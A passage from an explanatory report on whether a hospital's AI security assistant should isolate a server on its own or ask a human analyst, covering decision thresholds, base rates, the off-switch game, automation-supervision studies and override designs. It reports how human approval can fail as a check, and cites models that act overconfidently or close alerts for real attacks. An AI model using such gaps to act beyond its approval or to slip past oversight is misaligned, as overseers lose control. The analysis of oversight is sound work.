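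Smaller differences between simulated and real networks add to the problem. Some agents receive the network's state as a fixed-length list with one place per machine, so a new server has no place in it. Simulations leave out the late and missing logs found on real networks. Isolating a simulated machine takes effect at once, but a real command can fail because the machine is busy or its software is out of date. Simulated attackers tend to follow a handful of scripts, so an agent can learn to beat those scripts without learning much about real intruders.

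Designers can vary the layouts, users and attackers during training, which should make an agent less dependent on any one network. This helps with the kinds of variation they thought to include, but people tend to leave out details that haven't yet caused trouble, such as a contractor moving a backup job without telling anyone.

An earlier example of this gap comes from the Cyber Grand Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In its 2016 final, programs found, patched and exploited software flaws without human help. Dotterrer and colleagues report that the programs did well within the competition's prescribed file formats and types of flaw, but that their methods did not carry over to varied software and networks. The paper is an expert review from the US Army Cyber Institute, based on published work and three months of weekly discussions, so its conclusions about newer agents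 are informed judgement rather than the result of new tests.

Language models may narrow the gap. They read logs as text, so they don't need a fixed place in their input for each machine, and an operator can tell them in plain words that a ward depends on a certain server. They also have general knowledge from their training, such as that backups often run at night. But there is little evidence of how well they defend live networks. In 2026 Dotterrer and colleagues judged that current agents still fall short of what real operations require. The language-model systems they describe mostly find flaws in code, write patches or carry out attacks, while most agents that contain intrusions still use reinforcement learning. CyberAlly is an exception, but it was tested in a simulated port, so it is also unclear whether its results would transfer to a live network.

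Attackers can use the same technology more easily than defenders. Dotterrer and colleagues report that the newest language models can increasingly attack networks of several machines without special supporting software, and that one person can deploy such a tool with little infrastructure. A defender has to connect the assistant to existing systems, test it there and get agreement from the people whose work it may interrupt. An attacking agent that misreads one network can try another, while a defending agent has to protect a single network that patients depend on. The defending agent's operator has to decide how much to let it do before anyone can know its error rate on that network.

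## When to act and when to ask

At 02:10 the hospital's assistant can isolate the file server at once or wait for the analyst's answer. In decision theory, the better option is the one with the lower expected loss, which is the sum of the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. For the server, this gives a threshold probability of a real attack, above which it is better to act than to ask.

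### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the attack is real, given what the assistant has seen so far. Isolating the server wrongly causes harm F. If the attack is real, waiting a time T for approval causes harm L(T), and never stopping the attack causes harm M. The analyst rejects a necessary isolation with probability m and approves a wrong one with probability f.

In this example, we measure all harm in points, where one point is an hour's delay in one patient's care. Every number is invented. To keep the algebra short, we assign zero points to interrupting the analyst and to isolating the server during a real attack.

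| Choice | Cost if the attack is real | Cost if the activity is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | F |
| Ask, and the analyst approves | L(T) | F |
| Ask, and the analyst rejects | M | 0 |

Acting costs something only when the activity is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. The expected cost of asking is

p[(1 − m)L(T) + mM] + (1 − p)fF

Acting is better when its cost is the smaller of the two. Rearranging that inequality for p gives

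p > (1 − f)F / [(1 − f)F + (1 − m)L(T) + mM]

The term (1 − f)F is the harm that asking prevents when the activity is harmless. The other two terms are the harm that asking causes when the attack is real, usually because it delays the response and occasionally because nobody stops the attack.

Suppose F = 20, M = 500, m = 0.05 and f = 0.1, and the attack does 1.5 points of damage a minute, so L is 30 after 20 minutes. The threshold is then 18/(18 + 28.5 + 25), or about 0.25.

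| Situation | F | L(T) | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval takes 20 minutes | 20 | 30 | 0.25 |
| Approval takes 60 minutes | 20 | 90 | 0.14 |
| Approval takes 2 hours | 20 | 180 | 0.08 |
| Approval takes 20 minutes, but intensive care also uses the server | 400 | 30 | 0.87 |

The three delays are the means from the earlier queue example, at 3, 5 and 5.5 requests an hour. At a probability of 0.2, the assistant should therefore wake the analyst on a quiet night but act without her on a busy one. Using the mean delay works here only because the damage grows steadily. If the damage jumps when the intruder reaches the backups, the hospital has to average L over the possible delays, since a few very long waits may cause most of the harm.

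An analyst who approves every request has f = 1, which makes the threshold zero. Asking her only delays isolating the server, so her approval is no safeguard. Leaving the server alone may still be better than isolating it, with or without asking her.

The comparison assumes that correct isolation does no harm, which looks unrealistic because the ward loses its records whether or not the attack is real. This assumption makes little difference here, since asking usually leads to the same isolation 20 minutes later. If correct isolation also carries a 20-point penalty, the threshold rises only from 0.252 to 0.255.

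### Why a good detector still gives a low p

The threshold is useful only if the estimate of p is sensible, and people tend to overestimate p after an alarm. Suppose one in 1,000 events on a network is hostile, and a detector flags 99% of hostile events and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 events, it flags 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are real, so p is about 0.09. Because this is well below the threshold of 0.25, the assistant should ask or look for more evidence.

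The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of overlooking how rare something is when judging whether it has happened. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this to computer security, using the example of a small installation that produces 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false alarm rate, cutting detection from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%.

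Axelsson's figures were assumptions about a small network of the time, and he counted each intrusion as a single event. A real intruder often leaves traces in several places, which gives an assistant more evidence than one alarm.

### Looking for more evidence first

Suppose that after the alarm the assistant spends a minute checking which program opened the server's connections. In this invented example, the program is unfamiliar in 90% of real attacks and 9% of harmless cases, so finding an unfamiliar one multiplies the odds of an attack by ten. The odds rise from 99 to 999, or about one to ten, to roughly even. That raises p to 0.50, and the assistant isolates the server. If the program is the hospital's usual backup software, p falls to 0.01 and the assistant asks the analyst.

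Asking her straight after the alarm has an expected loss of 6.6 points. Making the check first lowers this to 3.9, including the damage an attacker would do in the extra minute. The gain depends on the check being independent of the alarm. If the detector already reacted to the unfamiliar program, looking at the program again adds no evidence, and multiplying the odds a second time would make the assistant overconfident.

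Another check is worthwhile only if its result could change the decision and the improvement outweighs the delay. Statisticians call this an optimal stopping problem. The classic solution, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s, is to keep sampling until the evidence for one hypothesis over the other passes an upper or lower limit. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) adapts the idea to language-model agents, which at each step either hand the task over or continue and observe their own uncertainty again.

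Delay helps the attacker, as the espionage campaign run with Claude showed. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which describes an autonomous cyber defender, observes that the best moment to act "is almost never when certainty is highest", because by then the attacker has moved ahead.

### Doing nothing, asking and acting

Besides acting or asking, the assistant can do nothing, and on most nights it should. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that chose among all three options. LookOut read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

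Horvitz gave each combination of action and user's goal a utility, a number for how good the outcome is. If A is the action and G the goal, the expected utility of acting is

p·u(A, G) + (1 − p)·u(A, not G)

and the expected utility of doing nothing has the same form. Plotted against p, each is a straight line, and the two lines cross at the probability where the choices are equally good. Asking adds another line. It is usually worse than acting when the user has the goal, because it takes time, and better than acting when the user doesn't. The result is two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting.

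For the file server, G is the presence of a real attack. If the assistant can only act or do nothing, it should act when p exceeds F/(F + M), which is 20/520, or about 0.04. An alarm with p = 0.09 therefore justifies isolating the server if nobody can answer, but not if the analyst can answer in 20 minutes. When the hospital withholds permission to act on weak evidence, it is relying on someone being available to answer.

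If the analyst is available and interrupting her carries no penalty, asking is better than doing nothing whenever p exceeds 0.004. With a threshold that low, she would be answering calls all night. Adding a penalty for each interruption raises the lowest value of p at which asking is the best choice and lowers the highest.

| Cost of interrupting the analyst | Ask if p exceeds | Act if p exceeds |
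|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.004 | 0.25 |
| 5 points | 0.016 | 0.18 |
| 16 points | Never | 0.04 |

*PACT* (2026), a study of robots that assist people, uses a simpler version of this trade-off in one of its methods. The robot asks when the estimated probability that a question is needed exceeds the harm of interrupting divided by the harm of a mistake. Horvitz treated an unwanted offer of help as more harmful when the user is absorbed in other work. Similarly, a question about a receptionist's laptop disrupts an analyst more when the analyst is containing a real intrusion.

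The lower threshold deserves as much care as the upper one, because the assistant also decides without the analyst when it closes an alert. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested two of Google's Gemini models as filters in a simulated network. A model could close an alert if it judged the activity benign with confidence of at least 0.7. The models closed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found. When a fixed policy let the weaker model close only lower-risk alerts, and only with confidence of at least 0.9, analysts could see 6 of the 17 attacks it had previously hidden.

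Even 90% confidence that an alert is harmless leaves a 10% chance of attack. Under the penalties invented for the hospital, the assistant should stay silent only when the chance of attack is below 0.4%, or below 1.6% if each interruption carries a five-point penalty. Canale's simulated company had different penalties, but a missed attack is so much worse than a needless question that the assistant should usually stay silent only when an attack is very unlikely.

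Horvitz also recommended that an uncertain program do less, but do it correctly. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week. The hospital's assistant could similarly block the server's new connections while asking about isolation, as suggested earlier. Suppose blocking does one point of damage if the activity is harmless, and cuts the damage during a 20-minute wait from 30 points to 10 if it is an attack. Blocking and asking is then the best choice for any p between 0.05 and 0.33, including the ordinary alarm at 0.09. The threshold for isolating the server immediately rises from 0.25 to 0.33, because the block reduces the damage done while waiting.

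### Comparing the human and the machine

A hospital may want to decide in advance whether a person or automation should handle a whole class of alarms. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes comparing the expected value of the two options. The comparison requires the probability that a failure has occurred, the rates at which the human and the automation miss failures and raise false alarms, and the harms and benefits of right and wrong decisions.

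For the file server's alarms, with p = 0.09 and the costs above, acting alone and asking the analyst have similar expected costs. If the assistant handles every alarm alone, isolating the server when the program is unfamiliar and otherwise doing nothing, the expected cost is 6.3 points per alarm. If it passes every alarm to the analyst, the expected cost is 6.6. The analyst misses only one attack in twenty, compared with the assistant's one in ten, but is slower, and everybody has to wait.

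Having the assistant isolate the server when the program is unfamiliar, and ask the analyst when it is familiar, costs only 3.9. Sheridan and Parasuraman's method can also compare different modes of automation, so a hospital can include this mixture among the candidates. A hospital that asked only whether the human or the machine is better would leave it out and conclude that the choice hardly matters.

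### The off-switch game

In these calculations the hospital gives the assistant a rule and the assistant follows it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* whether a machine whose goal is to do what is best for a human would defer to her without being told to. Their game has a robot, a human and one possible action, whose value to the human is U. The robot is unsure of U. It can act immediately, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

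If the robot acts immediately, the human can expect the average value of U. If it waits, a rational human permits the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, which avoids the losses. Waiting is therefore never worse than the robot's other choices, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The theorem resembles the standard result that free information never makes a rational decision worse on average, because the human's decision gives the robot information about what she wants.

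The proof assumes that the human never makes a mistake and that waiting does no harm. Isolating the hospital's server is worth 500 points if the attack is real and −20 if it isn't. At p = 0.25, the advantage of asking over acting shrinks as we relax those two assumptions.

| The analyst | Advantage of asking over acting |
|---|---|
| Never wrong, answers at once | 15 points |
| Wrong at the rates m = 0.05 and f = 0.1, answers at once | 7.25 points |
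| Wrong at those rates, answers after 20 minutes | 0.1 points |

Her errors cancel about half of the advantage of asking her, and the delay cancels nearly all the rest. The net benefit is close to zero because p = 0.25 is the threshold between acting and asking. At a higher p, or with a longer delay, asking her leads to a worse expected outcome than acting without her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed human error themselves, though not delay. They assumed that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If π is the probability that the human permits the action, the advantage of waiting is

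Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

E[π′] is the average rate at which the person's willingness to permit the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is worthwhile when the robot is unsure and her decisions follow what is good for her, but not when the robot has good reason for confidence and she decides erratically. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

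*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any distribution of beliefs and any pattern of human error, and calls the original's assumptions about both typically unrealistic. Those assumptions don't fit the file server, where isolation is worth either 500 points or −20. The result for a rational human still holds because it doesn't require a normal distribution.

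A more practical difficulty is that the analyst, unlike the human in the game, may not know whether the action is good for her. She knows only what the assistant shows her and what she can find out in a few minutes. Good evidence on her screen reduces both m and f, so it makes asking safer and more valuable.

### When the numbers are guesses

The main objection to this is that nobody knows p, F or M during an attack. The threshold of 0.25 follows exactly from its inputs, but tired people are estimating those inputs for an unfamiliar event, and the decimal places may make the estimates look more reliable than they are.

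The objection is strongest for p. The detector in the earlier example gives p = 0.09 if one event in 1,000 is hostile. The same alarm gives p = 0.01 if the true figure is one in 10,000, and p = 0.50 if it is one in 100, perhaps because a criminal group is attacking hospitals that week. An attacker can also try to push p up or down.

Asking a language model for p doesn't remove the problem. Canale measured two models' stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what happened. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. One model scored 0.25 and the other 0.18.

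*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or refer it to a person. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of conditions. They also differed in the level of accuracy at which they would act. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to refer at about 53%, while the closely related GPT-5-nano reached that point at 91%. The tasks had nothing to do with security, and newer models may behave differently, but a hospital that replaced one model with another could change the threshold for acting without noticing.

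*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on paired tasks and found that they tended to act too readily. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should have held back. Claude Opus 4.7, however, was better at holding back than at acting.

These results are a reason to keep the threshold out of the model. The hospital can write it into ordinary software, use the model's estimate only as an input, and correct that estimate against past cases. If only one in ten events that the model rated at 0.4 turned out to be attacks, the software should treat the model's next 0.4 as 0.1.

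The better reply to the objection is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the uncertain inputs and seeing whether the decision changes. The next table shows the results of halving and doubling each input while leaving the others at their original values.

| Input | Original value | Threshold if halved | Threshold if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of wrong isolation, F | 20 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
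| Loss from waiting, L(T) | 30 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Loss if never stopped, M | 500 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Chance of rejecting a necessary action, m | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Chance of approving a wrong action, f | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The threshold stays between 0.14 and 0.40 throughout. The assistant should still ask about an alarm at 0.09 and act on one at 0.50, so the hospital doesn't need to settle whether M is 400 or 700. If all five inputs are wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the threshold can be as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.65. Either of those decisions could then be wrong, but isolating the server at 0.9 and asking at 0.02 would still be right.

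Sensitivity analysis tests only the inputs somebody thought to vary, and it assumes the model's structure is right. For example, the formula treats m and f as fixed, though the analyst is probably most likely to approve a wrong isolation when the evidence has misled the assistant too. The formula also treats each decision separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a conceptual model in which the harm from an unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that go unreviewed, because later actions build on earlier mistakes. In its example of a low-stakes agent, reviewing about a fifth of the actions costs less than reviewing all or none of them.

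Much of the estimating can happen before an attack. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes an "action envelope", in which an accountable person decides in advance which actions a machine may take quickly. Every action in the envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The hospital could also make its estimates in advance, with its nurses taking part.

F is the input most likely to be badly out of date by 02:10. It is 20 points if the ward has printed its medication charts, but could be 400 if intensive care has started using the server since the last review. Raising F from 20 to 400 moves the threshold from 0.25 to 0.87, which reverses the decision at p = 0.50. A nurse on the ward may be able to settle which figure applies in a one-minute phone call.

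## How well people supervise an automated defender

The threshold for acting or asking was based on fixed error rates for the analyst, but those rates vary with how much she has practised, what she was doing before the request arrived and what the assistant shows her. A hospital that raises its assistant's level of autonomy therefore changes how well the analyst can check the assistant.

### What automation leaves for people to do

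The classic account of this problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is about factories and power stations. It argues that designers who think people are unreliable automate every task they can and leave operators the rest, which usually includes rare emergencies. Automation also removes the routine work that operators used to practise on, so they face the hardest cases with less skill than they would have had without it.

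Suppose the hospital's analyst used to investigate thirty ordinary alerts a week by hand. She learned which account runs the backups and which radiology machines are noisy on Sundays. Once the assistant handles those alerts, she stops learning this, and her next investigation may be of the file server at 02:10. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could supply this kind of knowledge, because people retain it by using it and seeing whether they were right. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Supervision at a hospital could likewise work well for several years and then weaken as the analysts who learned by hand leave, even if the software stays the same.

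Besides skill, the analyst needs time to understand the situation. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An analyst whom the assistant wakes at 02:10 has to take over suddenly, with very little information. If she has ten minutes to decide, that may not be enough to learn what a colleague on shift would already know.

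Watching the assistant all night would not solve this. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making them keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A security analyst's screen is usually full of alerts, so the half-hour limit may not apply to her. But if nearly all the alerts are false, the events she is looking for are still very rare.

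The hospital buys an assistant because it can weigh thousands of connections faster than a person can, so an analyst asked to confirm its conclusions does not have time to repeat the work. She can only judge whether a conclusion looks acceptable, and if she disagrees, she has no obvious way to tell which of them is wrong. Bainbridge called this kind of checking "an impossible task" and concluded that where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to reach them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. In an attack, that means giving up some of the speed the hospital wanted from the assistant.

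Bainbridge also suggested less expensive remedies. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on a simulator. In the same way, the hospital could leave a few ordinary alerts for its analyst to handle every night. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often on purpose to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. She also observed that the most successful automation may need the largest training budget, because its operators rarely intervene.

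*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that argues from scattered studies. Some of it concerns physical skills that an analyst doesn't need, such as timing a valve adjustment. Its claims about diagnosis and checking apply to analysts much more directly, and later experiments tested some of those claims.

### Losing track and trusting too much

Researchers describe the first danger as a loss of situation awareness, which is knowing the current state of the things that matter, understanding what it means and being able to anticipate what will happen next. The hospital's analyst lacks it if she doesn't know that the assistant blocked some of the server's connections five minutes ago, or that the ward is now working from printed charts. She can lose it even when every decision the assistant makes is correct.

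Automation bias is a different failure. Suppose the assistant reports ransomware, but the backup calendar on the analyst's other screen shows a job moved to 02:10 that could explain the alert. If she approves the isolation anyway, she makes an error of commission by following wrong advice. She makes an error of omission if, on another night, she dismisses several strange logins because she assumes the assistant would have warned her. Errors of omission are harder for the hospital to count because the assistant made no request and nobody recorded a decision.

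A better display can help an analyst who has lost track of events, but it may do little for one who saw the calendar and trusted the assistant over it.

### Eighteen experiments on the trade-off

Many researchers expect more automation to improve results while it works and worsen them when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis of this idea, which three of them published with another colleague in 2014. DOA stands for degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more of a given function or takes on a later one, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

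The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, counting those that did not differ significantly as tied. They calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. It is 1 when the rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when there is no consistent relation.

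| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation thus tended to help in routine conditions and hurt after a breakdown. The workload result was weaker and only borderline significant, and in two experiments people reported more work as automation increased. The correlations measure how consistently results rose or fell, not by how much, so a value of 0.51 does not mean that performance improved by 51%.

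The trade-off was steepest in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. The correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance rose to +0.68, while the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. A proposed explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation. For the hospital, this favours an assistant that gathers and analyses the evidence but lets the analyst choose the response.

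The figure of −0.90 is uncertain, however, because the results listed for each experiment suggest that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. Both came from the laboratory of some of the meta-analysis's authors. The direction of the effect is plausible, but two related experiments cannot establish its size.

"Breakdown" also has a narrow meaning in these experiments: the automation stopped completely and people had to do the task by hand. At the hospital, the equivalent is an attack on a night when the assistant is offline. An assistant that keeps running and confidently recommends the wrong isolation is a different problem. The meta-analysis counted failures to notice such errors as failures of situation awareness, where the evidence was weaker.

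It also found no safe middle setting. Each step up in automation seemed to add some risk after a breakdown, so a hospital cannot assume that level 5 gives it most of the benefit without extra risk. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, so professionals may behave differently.

### The nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked through realistic test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, both without automation and with a computerised system at three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

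Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most important objection is that a valve in the plant stuck open while the computerised procedures kept working. In the hospital example, this is like testing how an analyst copes with ransomware while her assistant works properly, when the worry is how she copes after the assistant goes wrong. Equipment faults can also cause automation failures, since automation often fails because the equipment it depends on gives it bad data. In 2009 a faulty altimeter led the automatic throttle on a Turkish Airlines flight to cut power before the aircraft crashed near Amsterdam. Still, if the procedure system gave correct support throughout the experiment, there is little reason to expect more of that support to do harm.

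They also questioned the measure of situation awareness. Crews rated how important various plant readings were, which is different from knowing their current values. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing that it is open, just as an analyst might rate the file server as critical without knowing that the assistant has just disconnected it.

The experiment had only eight crews, so it could easily have missed a real effect on performance. It also did not measure routine performance, which the lumberjack effect compares with performance after a failure. The crews reported more trouble with being "out of the loop" at higher degrees of automation. Their performance did not show this, but experienced operators may notice a danger before it causes a measurable error.

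In their answer, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion and again warned designers that evidence for the effect in complex work is lacking. Part of the disagreement is about method. In their earlier exchange with Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just in degree. If that is right, more student experiments would not help much.

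Given these objections, the nuclear study does not seem to refute the trade-off, but it is still a reason not to assume that the meta-analysis predicts what will happen in every workplace. The crews had several trained people, a clear procedure and no unrelated tasks, and any of these could protect against losing track. The hospital's analyst has similar professional experience, but her working conditions at night are closer to the students' because she is alone and has other alerts waiting.

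### An experiment with drone operators

A more recent experiment is closer to the hospital's choice because it varied how much say people had over the same machine decisions. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), participants searched for soldiers with four simulated drones and classified each target as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end of each five-minute mission, they chose a road without enemies for a supply convoy. The researchers analysed data from 41 of the 49 people who finished the study. These 41 had an average age of 24, and more than half had never flown a drone.

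Everyone worked under four conditions, in varying order. In the manual condition, the drones found targets and the person classified them. In the advice condition, the drones also suggested a classification. In the consent condition, the drones filled in the classification and the person confirmed or changed it. In what Rebensky and colleagues call the "veto" condition, the drones classified and confirmed each target, and the person could correct the result afterwards. This arrangement is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, whereas a veto window is level 6.

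| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Wrong road chosen, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto both led to significantly better identification, lower workload and less stress than manual control and advice, but did not differ significantly from each other. Advice saved people almost no work, because they still had to examine every picture and enter the answer themselves. The hospital's analyst may likewise be as busy as before if she has to investigate each suggestion from scratch.

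By design, the drones overlooked two targets in each mission and, except in the manual condition, misclassified two others. As autonomy rose, more of the misclassifications went uncorrected, and most did so under veto. People also found fewer of the overlooked targets under veto than in any other condition. Rebensky and colleagues suggest complacency as the reason and recommend that people approve each identification in military work. However, they report no significance test for these differences, and the numbers of wrong roads are too small to rank the conditions.

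The scores suggest that consent was also a weak safeguard. A mission had 26 targets by the paper's count, so drones that overlooked two and misclassified two would have been right about 22, or 85%, without human correction. If the identification score covers all 26, people under veto raised the total by about one target and people under consent by only slightly more. Both groups either left most of the drones' four mistakes in place or fixed them and added some of their own. This happened under consent even though the required click made people open each case.

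The setting probably made supervision easier than it would be at the hospital. The researchers told participants that the drones would be wrong about one time in ten, and each mission lasted only five minutes. An analyst who has seen her assistant isolate the right machine for eight months has more reason to relax. The researchers also removed six people as statistical outliers on measures of trust and distrust, and people with extreme levels of trust might supervise most differently. But professional analysts have knowledge that these participants lacked.

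The earlier threshold calculation can include such effects. If the analyst approves one in ten of the assistant's wrong isolations, the invented costs for the file server imply that the assistant should act alone when the probability of an attack exceeds 0.25. If months of good results lead her to approve half of them, the threshold falls to 0.16, because asking for her approval prevents less harm. A hospital that follows the formula without asking why she approves more wrong isolations could keep giving the assistant more autonomy as her checking gets worse, leaving her with even less practice each time.

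### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend troops and bases against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had mistaken for missiles. On 23 March one battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

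A British board of inquiry investigated the loss of the Tornado and found that the Patriot's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria were broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, not only those Iraq might have. The Tornado did not answer the electronic query that should have identified it, probably because its equipment had lost power. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had focused much more on recognising threats than on spotting false alarms. They saw a missile symbol coming towards them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

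People formally controlled the weapon and could have held their fire. But almost everything they knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to check, and the one independent check, the electronic query, had failed in a way that supported the wrong answer. If the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them, so it would be hard to call their decision careless on the evidence they had.

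In 2005, a US Defense Science Board task force criticised how the Patriot was operated more than the individuals involved. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software. It called for more operator involvement, and for changes to software, displays and training to make that possible. Another confirmation button would have involved operators more without making those changes.

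The task force also noted how many chances there were for error. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. That is more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile engaged, and several batteries might observe the same flight. The intrusion detector had the same base-rate problem. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare misclassification is likely to happen somewhere, and a crew trained mostly on real threats will tend to believe the alarm.

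The analyst at the second hospital described earlier, who sees only "ransomware, isolate?" and two buttons, is in much the same position as the Patriot crew. Her approval adds safety only if she knows, or can find out, something the assistant doesn't. Unlike a missile, though, which cannot be recalled, an isolated server can be reconnected, so the hospital can correct a mistaken approval if somebody notices it.

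### Security analysts and language models

Studies of working analysts are more encouraging, though they mostly observe different things. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts in a security operations centre asked a language model over ten months. The researchers work mainly at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the analysts worked for eSentire, which sells security monitoring. The study is therefore independent of the model's maker but not of the security industry.

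The analysts mainly asked the model to explain technical evidence, such as an unfamiliar command, or to improve their writing. Most exchanges took one to three turns. The analysts generally made the important judgements themselves. In the meta-analysis's terms, they used the model to analyse information and seldom to select an action, and people seem less likely to lose track of the situation when they use automation this way. They also started each exchange themselves, so they already had a case in mind when the answer arrived. Analysts lose both advantages when an assistant wakes them with a verdict it has already reached.

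Researchers cannot tell from a log of questions how often the analysts believed a wrong answer. If an analyst asks what a command does and accepts a plausible but wrong answer, the log looks the same as if the answer had been correct. The pattern of questions may also change as models improve and managers expect analysts to delegate more.

Larger claims about performance come from vendor-funded research. *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, had 148 analysts investigate two simulated alerts with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. The comparison group makes the study stronger evidence of a speed-up than the CyberAlly case study. But the assistant's maker, Dropzone AI, commissioned it, and a company is unlikely to commission a test on the alerts its product handles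 worst. Two alerts are also a small sample of analysts' work.

Those gains also come from an assistant helping with an investigation, where we would expect an improvement based on the earlier experiments. For the file server, the hospital instead needs to know how often an analyst rejects the isolation when the assistant is confident and wrong.

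## How a human blocks, stops or reverses the assistant

An analyst who recognises that an isolation is wrong still has to act in time. She can refuse permission beforehand, cancel the action during an announced countdown, stop it partway or undo it afterwards. These four kinds of override differ in what they require of her and in what happens if she never responds.

| Override | What she must notice | What she must understand | What she must do | If nobody responds |
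|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The request | The evidence for isolation and what the ward would lose | Agree or refuse | The server stays connected |
| Veto window | The announcement | The same, before the time runs out | Cancel | The assistant isolates the server |
| Stop during action | That the action has started | How far it has got and what a halt would leave behind | Halt it | The action runs to the end |
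| Reversal afterwards | That the server is offline without good reason | Everything the assistant changed, and whether reconnecting is safe | Restore the connection | The server stays offline |

### Approval before action

Approval can be slow or habitual, and it can also go out of date. Suppose the assistant asks at 02:10 for permission to act on a file server that one ward uses. At 02:25, intensive care moves its charts to that server because its own has slowed down. When the analyst approves the request at 02:40, the action will affect much more than she thinks. Requests should therefore expire after a few minutes, or the assistant should recheck the situation before acting and ask again if it has changed.

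The description she approves may also differ from the command that runs. She might approve "Isolate the file server" when the command would shut down a network switch that also connects the ward's printer and telephones. The hospital can tie each approval to an exact target, command and duration, and block anything that goes beyond them. Ordinary software outside the assistant should check this, because an assistant that has misdescribed a command is unlikely to catch the mistake.

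### Why a veto window can be too short

Suppose the analyst needs 30 seconds to notice an announcement, 60 to read it and 30 to decide, and the hospital has set a 60-second veto window. These times are invented.

| Time since the announcement | The analyst | The file server |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Is working on another alert | Connected |
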